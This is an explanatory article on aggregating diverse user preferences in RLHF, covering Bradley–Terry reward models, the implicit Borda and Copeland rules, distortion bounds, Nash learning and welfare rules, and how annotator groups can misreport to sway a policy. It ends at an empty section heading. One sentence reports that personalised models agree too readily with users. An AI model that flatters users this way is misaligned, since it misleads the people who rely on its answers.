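# Aggregating Diverse User Preferences into One Model: Welfare Rules and How Groups Can Manipulate Them

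## One model for groups that want different answers

Preference aggregation for a language model means choosing one way of answering for people who would rank the possible answers differently. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who writes "I'm struggling with a loss". Some people would want a reply that affirms their faith, while others would want a secular one about healing taking time. A developer with one model to deploy has to pick a reply, or a mix of replies, so some users will get a worse answer than a model built only for them would give. Social choice theory, the mathematical study of how to turn many people's preferences into one decision, took its modern form in the 1950s with voting in mind. Researchers began applying it to language models only in the last few years.

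Such disagreement is common, and most of it is within countries. For a survey by Zhang and colleagues, the pollster YouGov recruited 15,000 people in samples representative of the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 everyday prompts and picked among four responses to each: two that expressed opposite values, a balanced one, and a language model's default. In every country, people's choices varied widely between secular and traditional answers, and between those that stress self-expression and those that stress security. Country explained little of the variation, so a separate model for each country would leave most of the disagreement unresolved. On grief in particular, *Omissive Bias in Religious Representation* (2026) reports that human raters thought religion relevant to practical and personal questions more often than models mentioned it, and that their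 expectations varied with how religious they were. The problem is not limited to religion. In the data behind *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), many annotators judged the same pairs of answers to open-ended questions, and they often split over which was better.

Training a separate model for each group is sometimes the right choice. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) argues for this in general, but recommends keeping personalisation within bounds because systems tuned to each user's beliefs could erode the shared information that public debate needs. *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026) looks for more immediate side effects: models bring up personal details where they are irrelevant, narrow what a user sees, and agree too readily.

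Separate models also face practical obstacles. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, point out that a typical user supplies too little data to fit one. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, note that a national government may need one system for all its citizens, and that several AI systems with different goals may conflict. Some decisions also affect many people, no matter who is asking. Kidney allocation is a test case in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026), and a private model for each patient makes no sense there.

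The model could ask the grieving user whether religious comfort would be welcome, which is one of the remedies that *Omissive Bias in Religious Representation* suggests. But some users would rather not be asked, so the question is another candidate reply that people rank differently.

### From comparisons to a policy

A developer deploys a policy, which assigns a probability π(y | x) to each possible response y to a prompt x. The standard way to shape the policy is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which has three steps.

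The developer starts from a model that already writes fluent text, samples pairs of responses from it, and asks annotators which response in each pair they prefer. Annotators usually give only their choice, without a score or a reason.

Next comes the reward model, a learned function r that gives every response a score. The link between scores and choices is the Bradley–Terry model, which assumes that the chance of preferring y to y′ is a logistic function of the difference in their scores:

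P(y preferred to y′) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(y) − r(y′))))

If two responses have equal scores, each has a 50% chance of being chosen. A gap of 1 gives the higher-scoring response a 73% chance, and a gap of 3 gives it 95%. Fitting the reward model means finding the scores that make the recorded choices most likely, which is equivalent to minimising the sum of log(1 + exp(−(r(chosen) − r(rejected)))) over all comparisons. Since the reward model is usually a neural network that takes the text as input, it can also score responses that no annotator has seen. Only gaps enter the formula, so adding 100 to every score would leave the probabilities unchanged, which makes it hard to compare one group's scores with another's.

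The last step trains the policy to earn high scores, with a penalty for drifting from the starting model π₀. For each prompt, training looks for the policy that maximises

E[r(y)] − (1/β) · KL(π, π₀)

where E[r(y)] is the average score of the policy's responses. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of log(π(y)/π₀(y)) over responses drawn from π. It is zero when the two policies coincide, and it grows as π favours responses that π₀ rarely gives. The number β sets how hard training pushes towards high scores. (Many papers put β in front of the penalty instead, and there a large β means a cautious policy.)

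If training reaches the exact optimum, each response has a probability proportional to π₀(y) · exp(β r(y)). Suppose two responses start out equally likely and their scores differ by 0.5. The higher-scoring one gets 62% of their combined probability when β = 1 and 99.3% when β = 10. This is why Halpern and colleagues warn that aggregation errors that look minor in the reward model can become large in the policy.

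The standard pipeline fits one reward function, r, to everybody's comparisons. That would be harmless if all the choices reflected a single true reward function and disagreement were only noise. Shapira, Xiong and Singh, in *Multi-Objective and Pluralist Human Alignment of AI Models*, think that disagreements are often substantive. If so, the fit combines people's preferences by a rule that nobody chose. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) makes the same point about pooled labels from unrepresentative contractors: a policy trained on them follows an implicit aggregation rule, not society's preferences.

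### Two groups and three responses

In a small invented example, two groups of users assign different values to three candidate responses to the grieving user.

| Response | What it offers | Utility for group 1 (60% of users) | Utility for group 2 (40% of users) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Secular advice only | 10 | 1 |
| B | Secular advice with a line about faith | 6 | 4 |
| C | Religious and secular comfort in equal measure | 4.5 | 4.5 |

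A group is a set of people whom the designer treats as sharing one set of preferences; some papers say "party" or "subpopulation". A utility is a number for how good a response or policy is for a group. Group 1 ranks A over B over C, and group 2 ranks C over B over A. Utilities also measure how strong these preferences are, which rankings don't. Group 1 cares a good deal about getting A, while group 2 mostly wants to avoid A and is nearly indifferent between B and C.

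If these utilities also serve as Bradley–Terry scores, a member of group 1 will choose A over B 98% of the time, but a member of group 2 will choose C over B only 62% of the time. With only a handful of comparisons, we would detect the first preference but could easily miss the second.

The policy can be a lottery, which picks among responses at random with fixed probabilities. A group's utility from a lottery is the average of its utilities for the responses, weighted by those probabilities. An even lottery between A and C gives group 1 a utility of 7.25 and group 2 a utility of 2.75. Language models already sample their responses, so lotteries require nothing extra to run. Conitzer and colleagues see a case for them on controversial questions, where any single answer leaves out considerations on some side. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based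 Alignment*, also treat the learned policy as a lottery when they measure how much welfare it loses. A good compromise response can still be better than a lottery. If a lottery between A and C gives group 1 a utility of 6, the same as B does, it gives group 2 about 3.5, while B gives group 2 a utility of 4.

To choose among A, B, C and all lotteries over them, the designer needs a welfare rule, a formula that combines the groups' utilities into one number to maximise. The main candidates are the sum of the utilities (the utilitarian rule), their product (Nash welfare, which is unrelated to Nash equilibrium) and the utility of the worst-off group (maximin, or the egalitarian rule).

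Real populations don't divide as neatly as the example. In the survey by Zhang and colleagues, people's scores formed a single cluster around the balanced answers rather than two separate ones, with many people far from the center in every direction. Where to divide such a population into groups is partly the designer's choice, and a different division gives different group utilities.

So far the table has shown the groups' true preferences, but a designer sees only what they report. A misreport is feedback that differs from a group's true preferences, given in order to change the policy. Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, define this formally for individual annotators. An honest annotator chooses according to the Bradley–Terry formula with their true utilities, and so will sometimes pick the response they like less, which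 is noise and not a misreport. An annotator misreports by choosing as if they had different utilities.

A rule is strategyproof if no participant can ever gain by misreporting, whatever the others report. Write U(i, truth) for participant i's expected utility from the final policy after honest feedback, and U(i, lie) for the same after a misreport, with the true utilities doing the valuing in both cases. Strategyproofness requires

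U(i, truth) ≥ U(i, lie)

for every participant, every possible misreport and every set of reports from the others. This is a demanding condition, since it must hold even for someone who knows exactly what everyone else has said. Kleine Buening and colleagues also define a weaker version, under which a misreport may bring a gain but never one larger than a small amount ε. A designer has reason to care about either version because, as Wojtowicz and colleagues observe, a participant who bends the policy in their own favour imposes a cost on the rest.

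### How this differs from an election

Much of social choice theory assumes a fixed list of candidates and a fixed set of voters, each of whom ranks the whole list. *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF* (Dai and Fleisig, 2024) describes how far RLHF departs from these assumptions.

Annotators see only a sample of the unlimited possible responses, so a rule must also rank responses that nobody has compared. The sample is also skewed, because it usually comes from language models. When Zhang and colleagues drew sets of four responses from each of 21 models, on average only 15% of the sets contained a response that leaned towards traditional values, so annotators who preferred such a response would usually have had none to choose. Prompting for four responses that represent diverse values raised the figure to 60%, so the skew is at least partly fixable.

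A few annotators also stand in for many users. Zhang and colleagues count 115 annotators behind HH, a widely used preference dataset from the AI company Anthropic, 1,500 behind the PRISM dataset and 3,603 behind their own. In HH and PRISM, only one person judged each prompt, so there is no vote on what to say to the grieving user. The developer has to infer group 2's view from what some of its members said about other prompts. Halpern and colleagues describe three inferences of this kind: from judged responses to new ones, from the collected prompts to new ones, and from the annotators to the wider population.

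Finally, unlike an election, reward modelling produces scores rather than a winner. Users interact only with the policy trained on those scores, and Halpern and colleagues stress that a reward model with attractive properties need not produce a policy that shares them.

This last difference affects how seriously to take misreporting. Dai and Fleisig consider strategyproofness a less pressing concern in RLHF because the alternatives are so numerous and the output is a scoring rule, not a single winner. Kleine Buening and colleagues assume instead that annotators care about the final policy and treat the reward estimate as a means to it. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) goes further and describes annotators as strategic once they understand the aggregation rule. Dai and Fleisig have a point about the number of alternatives, since one annotator sees few of them and may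 struggle to predict how a false answer will affect the rest. Their point about scores seems weaker, because training pushes the policy towards whatever scores well, and with a large β a modest shift in the scores can change the answer nearly every user receives.

### The decisions a designer faces

Conitzer and colleagues begin with the inputs to the process, and Wojtowicz and colleagues with the questions that remain once a developer knows what each person or group prefers. Put together, and extended to training and testing, they give roughly this order:

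1. Which responses will annotators compare, who will the annotators be, and in what form will they give their feedback?
2. Is the rule hidden in ordinary pooled training acceptable, or should the developer record which group each comparison came from?
3. Which welfare rule should replace the hidden one, and should a larger group count for more?
4. How can the developer estimate each group's utilities on a scale that allows comparison between groups?
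5. What training procedure will produce a single policy that does well by the chosen rule?
6. How much could a group gain by misreporting, and how much welfare is it worth giving up to reduce that gain?
7. What tests should the rule pass before anyone relies on it?

The order is not strict. A designer who learns at the sixth step that the chosen rule is easy to manipulate may well go back to the third.

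## What training on pooled comparisons already decides

Pooled training, which doesn't record who made each comparison, implicitly applies Borda count, a voting rule that Jean-Charles de Borda proposed for elections in the 18th century. A reward model ranks responses by Borda count if it has enough data and can give each response any score.

### The Borda rule inside the reward model

Let p(y, z) be the share of pooled comparisons between y and z in which the annotator chose y. The Borda score of y is the sum of these shares over every other response z:

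Borda(y) = Σ p(y, z)

In an election, this amounts to each voter giving a candidate one point for every candidate ranked below it.

The proof is short. Assume that annotators compare every pair equally often. At the scores that minimise the Bradley–Terry loss, the derivative of the loss with respect to each r(y) is zero. With σ for the logistic function, this means

Σ σ(r(y) − r(z)) = Σ p(y, z) = Borda(y)

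so the wins that the fitted model predicts for y add up to the wins y really had. Now add σ(0) = ½ to both ends. The sum on the left then runs over all responses, y included, which makes it the same function of r(y) whichever response y is. That function increases with r(y), so one response has a higher reward than another exactly when it has a higher Borda score.

Halpern and colleagues trace the equation to a 1929 paper by Ernst Zermelo on tournament results. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, stated the theorem for RLHF and noted that annotators therefore have a reason to misreport their preferences, since the Borda count can be manipulated.

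In the running example, group 1 (60% of users) ranks A over B over C and group 2 (40%) ranks C over B over A. If annotators always choose the response their group prefers, the scores are:

| Response | Share won against A | Share won against B | Share won against C | Borda score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| B | 0.4 | – | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| C | 0.4 | 0.4 | – | 0.8 |

The Bradley–Terry rewards that fit these shares are about 0.27 for A, 0 for B and −0.27 for C. These gaps are small, but their effect depends on β. If the starting model gives each response equally often, training with β = 1 raises the probability of A only to 43%, while β = 10 raises it to 93%. With β = 10, group 2's utility falls from 3.2 under the starting model to 1.2, while group 1's rises from 6.8 to 9.7. Noisy choices that follow the Bradley–Terry formula change the Borda scores slightly, to 1.22, 1.03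 and 0.75, but the order stays the same.

If the groups are of equal size and annotators always choose their favourite, all three responses score 1.0, so the data don't show that B is a compromise. Zhong, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Pluralistic Alignment*, use a symmetrical version of this case, in which half the population values A, B and C at 1, ½ and 0 and the other half values them at 0, ½ and 1. In that version, the responses tie even when choices are noisy. Chance variation in the sample, or an arbitrary tie-break, may then select A or C and leave half the population with nothing. An even lottery between A and C would give both halves ½ on average, just as B does, but pooled training doesn't favour that lottery either. Zhong and colleagues propose keeping the group labels, fitting a reward for each group, and only then applying a welfare rule.

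Halpern and colleagues describe Borda as rewarding broad acceptability over intense or narrow-majority support, and mention the common complaint that it favours bland options. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with five people and three colours. Two people rank red over green over blue, and three rank blue over red over green. Red gets 7 points, blue 6 and green 2, so red wins although a majority puts blue first. It is debatable whether this is a fault, since nobody ranks red last.

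In the running example, though, that reputation doesn't help B. Both groups rank it second of three, so its score is 1.0 whatever the groups' sizes, and the larger group gets its favourite. Adding an irrelevant candidate could make B win. Suppose the candidates also include B′, a paraphrase of B that everyone likes slightly less. Group 1 now ranks A, B, B′, C and group 2 ranks C, B, B′, A. The scores become 2.0 for B, 1.8 for A, 1.2 for C and 1.0 for B′, so B wins although nobody has changed their mind about A, B or C.

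This matters more for a reward model than for an election because language models produce many paraphrases. Halpern and colleagues describe a fix that weights each response by how much of the space of possible responses lies closest to it, so near-duplicates share their influence. The designer still has to decide which responses count as close.

Borda also ignores how much is at stake for each person, except where noise in the choices reveals it. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine an assistant for college applicants. Most of its customers come from well-off families and would rather read about something other than the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students, so training makes the assistant mention it less. The majority gains slightly, while poorer students lose information they rely on to afford college. If annotators gave numerical ratings instead, a least-squares fit would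 recover each response's average rating, so a large loss to a few people would count for more.

### Majority labels produce a different rule

Some developers ask several annotators about each pair and keep only the majority's choice. Halpern and colleagues say many prominent deployments do this, treating dissent as noise. The majority vote replaces every p(y, z) with 1 or 0. By the same proof, the reward model then ranks responses by how many pairwise majority contests they win, which is the Copeland rule.

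In the running example, A wins two contests, B one and C none. A 51:49 split would give the same result, because majority labels don't record the size of the minority. With raw labels, group 2's choices held the gap between A and B to 0.27, but with majority labels A wins every recorded comparison, so the loss keeps falling as the gap grows, and only regularisation or stopping training early limits it. In the colour example, Copeland selects blue, which beats both other colours by three votes to two.

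A designer who believes that most disagreement comes from carelessness has a decent argument for using majority labels, since they remove mistakes from the data. But if the disagreement is real, majority labels remove the minority's preferences before training starts.

Many datasets have only one judgment per comparison. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) credits Xiao and colleagues with showing that RLHF does respect pairwise majorities in this case. That is probably only weak reassurance, because the "majority" for each comparison is one person's judgment, and that person may not agree with most users.

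### How a reward model can overrule everyone

The Borda theorem assumes that each response's score can be set independently. A real reward model computes all its scores from shared parameters, so it can fail even the minimal requirement that a response everyone prefers gets the higher score. Every standard voting rule meets this requirement, known as unanimity or Pareto optimality. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) proved in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* that a linear reward model can violate it when trained with the Bradley–Terry loss or any of a wide class of other convex losses. In a linear model, the network turns each response into a list of features, and the reward is a weighted sum of them.

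A simplified version of their construction fits the running example. Each response has two features, with A at (2, 1), B at (1, 1) and C at (0, 0). Group 1 weights the features by (1, 5) and group 2 by (−1, 0), which reproduces their rankings. A tiny revision of C, called C′, is at (−0.01, 0.005). Group 1 values C′ at 0.015 and group 2 at 0.01, while both value C at 0, so everyone prefers C′. A Bradley–Terry fit to all the comparisons, with the groups at 60:40, gives feature weights of about 0.19 and 0.13. The reward is then 0 for C and about −0.001 for C′, so the fitted model ranks C above C′, contrary to both groups' preferences.

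This happens because the large, contested comparisons determine the weights. C and C′ are so alike that misordering them adds almost nothing to the loss, whereas changing the weights to correct the order would worsen the fit on A and B. Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, compare this to spending a limited budget. Disagreement keeps the weights small, and the fit prioritizes the comparisons that are most common or involve the largest differences. They also show that a richer model does not fully solve the problem, because unanimity can still fail for polynomial rewards of any fixed degree and for networks with one hidden layer of fixed width.

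Ge and colleagues prove that any rule that uses only majority preferences and must output a linear reward will also sometimes reverse a unanimous preference. They propose a rule that fills the ranking from the top, choosing for each place the response with the highest Copeland score among those a linear reward could put there without contradicting a unanimous preference. Hollender and Kraiczy instead consider which data would avoid the problem. They show that, under suitable assumptions, a linear fit respects unanimous preferences in an idealised setting where comparisons point in all directions of the feature space equally often and the compared responses differ by equal amounts.

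How often any of this happens in practice is less clear. The reversed pair in the example is nearly identical, so hardly anyone would notice, and Hollender and Kraiczy point out that large groups of annotators seldom agree unanimously in the first place. They consider the result more relevant when the "voters" are a few written principles, such as helpfulness and harmlessness. Nasipuri, Chowdhury and Roy (2026), in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, did look at real annotators. They designed a linear fit that pays a direct penalty for contradicting unanimous or majority preferences, and on a dataset with individual labels it produced 16% fewer such contradictions than the ordinary Bradley–Terry fit. Ordinary fits do make these errors, then, though most of the contradictions remained under the new method. (Nasipuri and colleagues also found a wrong parameter value in Ge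 and colleagues' proof, which is easy to correct and leaves the theorem standing.)

### What happens to a minority

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, put a lower bound on what a group loses when a developer trains on one pooled reward. They define the alignment gap of group u as the difference between two values of u's own training objective (its true reward minus the KL penalty), one for the policy trained only for u and one for the pooled policy. Their theorem says

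gap(u) ≥ K · ε · (1 − share of u)

where K is a positive constant that depends on the features and on the strength of the KL penalty. The term ε measures how distinctive the group is. It is the distance between u's preferences and those of some reference group, minus the largest such distance for any other group, and the theorem needs it to be positive.

The paper calls this an impossibility result, but the formula shows less than that name suggests. As a group shrinks from half the population to almost nobody, the factor in brackets only doubles. When groups want different things, any single policy leaves a gap for at least one of them, even a policy trained for maximin. In the running example, a policy made for group 2 would give it 4.5, but no single policy can do that and also give group 1 its 10. The bound confirms that pooling leaves some group with less than its own policy would give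 it, but it doesn't show that another rule would do better.

In the experiment that accompanies the theorem, Chakraborty and colleagues had GPT-4 play two groups of users with conflicting tastes, trained one reward model on their pooled choices, and varied the ratio between the groups. The base model was Tulu2-7B, which was small even for 2024. Accuracy here is the share of a group's held-out choices that the reward model predicts correctly.

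| Majority to minority | Accuracy for the majority | Accuracy for the minority | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 0.668 | 0.704 | 0.686 |
| 2:1 | 0.728 | 0.488 | 0.608 |
| 6:1 | 0.724 | 0.452 | 0.588 |
| 10:1 | 0.716 | 0.420 | 0.568 |

Minority accuracy falls from 0.704 to 0.42, and about three quarters of that fall comes between 1:1 and 2:1. From 2:1 on, the model does worse for the minority than a coin toss. We would expect this pattern from the Borda theorem, because on a question that splits the groups cleanly, the order of the scores flips as soon as one group passes half, and a larger majority only widens the gap.

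At 10:1, majority accuracy is 0.716. This is higher than at 1:1 but below the peak at 2:1, so the majority gains little from outnumbering the others ten to one. In a smaller test with GPT-2, 80% of the simulated annotators wanted positive film reviews and 20% wanted short ones. The pooled policy wrote positive reviews and ignored length. These tests used old models and simulated people, but a stronger model would not obviously do better, because it would learn from labels with the same problem.

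### Distortion, or how much average utility is at risk

We can also hold pooled training to a weaker standard than giving each group what it wants, and ask only that users be well off on average. It meets this standard in the running example, where the average utility over all users is 6.4 for A, 5.2 for B and 4.5 for C, so the Borda winner, A, is also the best response by this measure.

That was partly luck. Suppose group 1 valued A at 7 instead of 10. If annotators always chose their favourite, the data would be the same as before and A would win again, even though its average value is 4.6 and B's is 5.2. If they followed the Bradley–Terry formula instead, group 1 would choose A over B only 73% of the time, which is enough to make B the Borda winner. So noise in people's choices carries some information about how much they care.

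*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) studies how well a method can do with this information. It scales every user's utilities to lie between 0 and 1, and assumes that a user chooses y over z with probability σ(η(u(y) − u(z))), where η sets how reliably choices follow utilities. The paper writes η as β, but it is unrelated to the β that controls how hard training pushes. The running example has η = 10 once we divide its utilities by 10. The distortion of a method is the highest average utility that any policy could reach, divided by the average utility of the policy the method learns, in the worst case over populations and with unlimited data. A distortion of 1 is perfect, and a distortion of 5 means that the method may achieve only a fifth of the highest possible average utility.

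When each user supplies one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

D(η) = (η/2) · (1 + e^(−η)) / (1 − e^(−η))

which is close to η/2 once η is large. The Borda winner's distortion is at most the square of this number.

| η | Lowest distortion any method can guarantee | Upper bound for the Borda winner |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 2.53 | 6.42 |
| 10 | 5.00 | 25.0 |

Gölz and colleagues also show that, for large η, Borda's distortion is at least about η, twice the minimum. It is at most a multiple of η².

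The minimum exists because the logistic curve flattens. Suppose η = 10 and just under 5% of users value response *a* at 1 and every other response at 0. The remaining users value *a* at 0 and every other response at 0.01. The first group almost always chooses *a*, while the second chooses against it only slightly more than half the time, so the pooled choices split evenly between any two responses. No amount of this data can identify *a*, and with many responses a guess will almost always miss it, even though *a* has an average utility of about 0.048 and the others about 0.0095, a ratio of 5.

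The KL penalty can make RLHF's distortion much worse. In another construction by Gölz and colleagues, nearly all comparisons involve a popular response c that the starting model almost never writes. The policy can't move far enough from the starting model to use c, so in effect it chooses between two other responses, a and b. Their rewards mostly reflect how each did against c. A tiny minority that loves b can give b the better record against c, even though a is far better for people on average. Distortion then grows exponentially with η.

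This depends on comparing responses that the model would rarely produce. Developers can avoid this problem by sampling candidates from the starting model, although Gölz and colleagues leave open how bad RLHF can be in that case. All these figures are also worst cases, and RLHF may do better with real populations. Halpern and colleagues cite a 2026 follow-up, co-written by Haghtalab, whose title calls RLHF "a decent utilitarian aligner".

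### Maximal lotteries and Nash learning

One method reaches the minimum D(η) without a reward model. The margin of y over z is p(y, z) − p(z, y), the share of annotators who chose y minus the share who chose z. A maximal lottery is a lottery over responses whose expected margin against every other lottery is at least zero. If we draw one response from it and one from any rival lottery, annotators will choose the first at least half the time. A maximal lottery always exists, by John von Neumann's theorem on two-player zero-sum games.

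If some response beats every other by a majority, the maximal lottery gives that response with certainty. It randomizes when majority preferences form a cycle. Suppose a third of users rank A over B over C, a third B over C over A, and a third C over A over B. A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by two to one, so the maximal lottery gives each response a third of the time. A reward model cannot represent this cycle, because its scores always rank the responses in a single order.

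Nash learning from human feedback applies the idea to whole policies. The developer trains a model to predict which of two responses people would choose, then trains the policy against versions of itself, rewarding it for responses the model predicts people would choose over its opponent's. Training aims for a Nash equilibrium, a policy that no other policy beats on average when both are subject to a KL penalty. Despite the shared name, this training does not aim to maximize Nash welfare.

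The proof that this method reaches the minimum takes only a few lines. Let π be the equilibrium policy, π* the policy with the highest average utility, and U the average utility of each. Since no policy beats π, annotators choose its responses over those of π* at least half the time. For utilities between 0 and 1, Gölz and colleagues bound the logistic curve by straight lines:

σ(η(u − v)) − ½ ≤ η(Lu − ℓv)

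Here L = ¼ is the slope of the curve at zero, and ℓ = (σ(η) − ½)/η is its average slope between 0 and η. Averaging over users and responses gives 0 ≤ L·U(π) − ℓ·U(π*). So U(π*)/U(π) is at most L/ℓ, which equals D(η). The guarantee for Borda has a square because its proof has to use the straight-line bound twice. The guarantee for Nash learning also holds with the KL penalty, provided we compare π only with policies that stay as close to the starting model.

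The two rules can disagree in the running example. With equal groups and noisy choices, A wins 51% of comparisons against each of B and C, so the maximal lottery always picks A. B has the highest Borda score, 1.08 against 1.03 for A, because it beats C comfortably. A has the higher average utility, 5.5 to 5.0, so Nash learning does better here by the standard distortion uses, but it leaves group 2 with a utility of 1.

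At 60:40 both rules select A, so group 2 does no better under the method with the optimal guarantee than under ordinary RLHF. That guarantee covers the average over the whole population, and Brodkey and colleagues stress that it does not extend to subgroups. They tested this on people's ratings of four coffees, training on one simulated comparison per person. Under Nash learning, the worst-served group had an average distortion of 1.28, measured against the best lottery for each group. Their own method reduced this to 1.08, but it gives different groups different lotteries, so a developer who must give everyone the same policy cannot use it.

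## Choosing between the sum, the product and the minimum of utilities

A designer who records which group each comparison came from and estimates each group's utilities separately can choose a welfare rule openly. In the running example, with the groups weighted equally, the utilitarian rule (the sum), Nash welfare (the product) and maximin (the minimum) give three different answers.

| Response | Utilities of groups 1 and 2 | Sum | Product | Minimum |
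|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 and 1 | 11 | 10 | 1 |
| B | 6 and 4 | 10 | 24 | 4 |
| C | 4.5 and 4.5 | 9 | 20.25 | 4.5 |

The sum selects A, the product B and the minimum C.

Lotteries don't change these answers. A lottery's sum is an average of the sums in the table, so it can't exceed 11. For the minimum, group 2 gets 4.5 from C and less from A or B, so any lottery that includes A or B gives group 2 less than 4.5.

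Showing that no lottery has a higher product than B takes one more step. We divide group 1's utilities by 6 and group 2's by 4, so that B gives each group a utility of 1. This divides every product by 24, so their order doesn't change. The two groups' utilities now add up to 1.92 for A (1.67 and 0.25), 2 for B, and 1.88 for C (0.75 and 1.125). None of these sums exceeds 2, so no lottery's sum can either. Two positive numbers that add up to at most 2 have a product of at most 1, and B already has a product of 1.

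### One family, and a way to break ties

All three rules belong to what economists call the isoelastic family. For n groups with positive utilities, it is

W(u) = ((u₁^ρ + … + uₙ^ρ) / n)^(1/ρ)

With ρ = 1 this is the average, which ranks policies as the sum does. As ρ approaches 0 it becomes the geometric mean, which ranks them as the product does, and as ρ approaches minus infinity it becomes the minimum. (Some papers use α = 1 − ρ and call it inequality aversion, so the three rules have α = 0, 1 and infinity.)

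If the designer must pick one of the three responses, A is best for ρ above about 0.77, C is best below about −4.7, and B is best in between. With lotteries, the best policy changes gradually. It is B alone for ρ between about −1.7 and 0.29, a mix of B and C below that range, and a mix of A and B above it until about 0.88, where it becomes A alone. A designer who is unsure about ρ therefore has some reason to choose B.

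Six conditions lead to this family, as Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues note in *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences* (2022), so it is less arbitrary than it looks. In the standard derivation, the first four require that welfare rises when any group gains, that the groups' names don't matter, that small changes in utility never make welfare jump, and that a group indifferent between two policies has no influence on which ranks higher. With three or more groups, any rule that meets these four must sum some increasing function of each group's utility. The fifth requires that multiplying everyone's utilities by the same number leaves the ranking unchanged, which narrows the function to a power or a logarithm. The sixth requires that moving utility from a better-off group to a worse-off one never lowers welfare, which keeps ρ at or below 1.

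Maximin is only a limiting case of the family, and it fails the first condition. Suppose a response D gave the groups 7 and 4.5. Maximin would rank C and D equally, although D is better for group 1 and no worse for group 2. Leximin fixes this by comparing two policies by their worst-off groups, then, if those tie, by their second-worst-off groups, and so on. It would choose D over C, and it still chooses C from the original three.

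*Welfare as a Guiding Principle for Machine Learning* (2025) gives two other formulas. One orders the groups from worst off to best off and weights their utilities by α, α², α³ and so on, which approximates leximin when α is small. In the example, it selects C for α below 1/3, B between 1/3 and 3/4, and A above 3/4. The other takes the average utility and subtracts λ times the variance. This seems risky because a developer could raise the score by making the response worse for one group and better for nobody. With λ = 0.2, for example, reducing group 1's utility from A to 9 raises A's score from 1.45 to 1.8.

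### Adding utilities

The best-known argument for the sum rests on a theorem from the economist John Harsanyi's 1955 paper, *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*. The theorem concerns lotteries, so it seems well suited to language models. Greaves's *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism* states it with three conditions. First, each individual's ranking of lotteries must obey expected utility theory, which values a lottery at the probability-weighted average of the values of its outcomes. Second, the overall ranking, of which lotteries are better all things considered, must obey it too. Third, if one lottery is at least as good as another for everyone, it must be at least as good overall, and better overall if it is better for someone.

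It follows that the overall ranking orders options by a sum of individual utilities, each on a suitable scale. The last condition means, roughly, that overall value can depend only on the individuals' expected utilities. Under expected utility theory, the value of an even lottery is the average of the values of the two options it mixes, and a function of utilities that always averages in this way is a weighted sum.

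Wojtowicz and colleagues cite Harsanyi's theorem to justify considering only weighted sums in alignment. But the theorem doesn't specify the weights, so it doesn't by itself justify choosing A in the running example. The weighted sum selects A if group 1 has more than 3/7 of the weight, B if it has between 1/4 and 3/7, and C if it has less than 1/4.

It is also not obvious that the overall ranking should obey expected utility theory. Suppose response X gives two groups utilities of 1 and 0, and response Y gives them 0 and 1. Under expected utility theory, if X and Y are equally good, an even lottery between them is no better than either. But the product and the minimum of the groups' expected utilities are both higher for the lottery. The economist Peter Diamond objected to Harsanyi in 1967 that the lottery can indeed be better, since it gives both sides a fair chance. The objection seems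 stronger for a chatbot, which would repeat the lottery in thousands of conversations a day. Each group would then almost certainly get about half of what it wants, leaving little of the risk that Harsanyi's theorem is about.

Another dispute is over whether the utilities summed in Harsanyi's theorem measure well-being. The economists Amartya Sen and John Weymark argued that utilities inferred from choices between lotteries need not do so, in which case adding them is not utilitarianism. Greaves replies that "well-being" had no precise scale before decision theory, so Harsanyi was entitled to use these utilities to supply one. A designer can probably ignore this dispute, because reward-model scores come from noisy comparisons rather than choices between lotteries. Connecting those scores with either lottery-based utility or well-being would take a further argument.

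The most common worry about the sum is that maximizing it can sacrifice a minority. In the symmetrical example from Zhong and colleagues, the compromise B has the same sum as an answer that leaves half the population with nothing, but B has a higher product and a higher minimum.

A utilitarian can reply that the sum protects a minority with enough at stake. A beats B in the running example because group 1 gains 4 and group 2 loses 3. If group 2 lost more than 4, B would win. *Social welfare functionals and interpersonal comparability* (d'Aspremont and Gevers, 2002) adds that the sum can favour equality when utility rises ever more slowly with income, because a transfer to a poorer person then raises the total. This argument works well for money but helps less with a reply to a grieving user, which the designer can't divide up.

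A designer can also maximise the sum while limiting the harm to any individual or group. Wojtowicz and colleagues show how to do this for a weighted sum, with protection of the worst-off as a special case. Suppose the designer in the running example required a utility of at least 3 for each group, a threshold they would still have to justify. The best policy would then give A a third of the time and B two thirds. Group 1 would get 7.33, group 2 would get 3, and the total would fall only from 11 to 10.33.

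### Multiplying utilities

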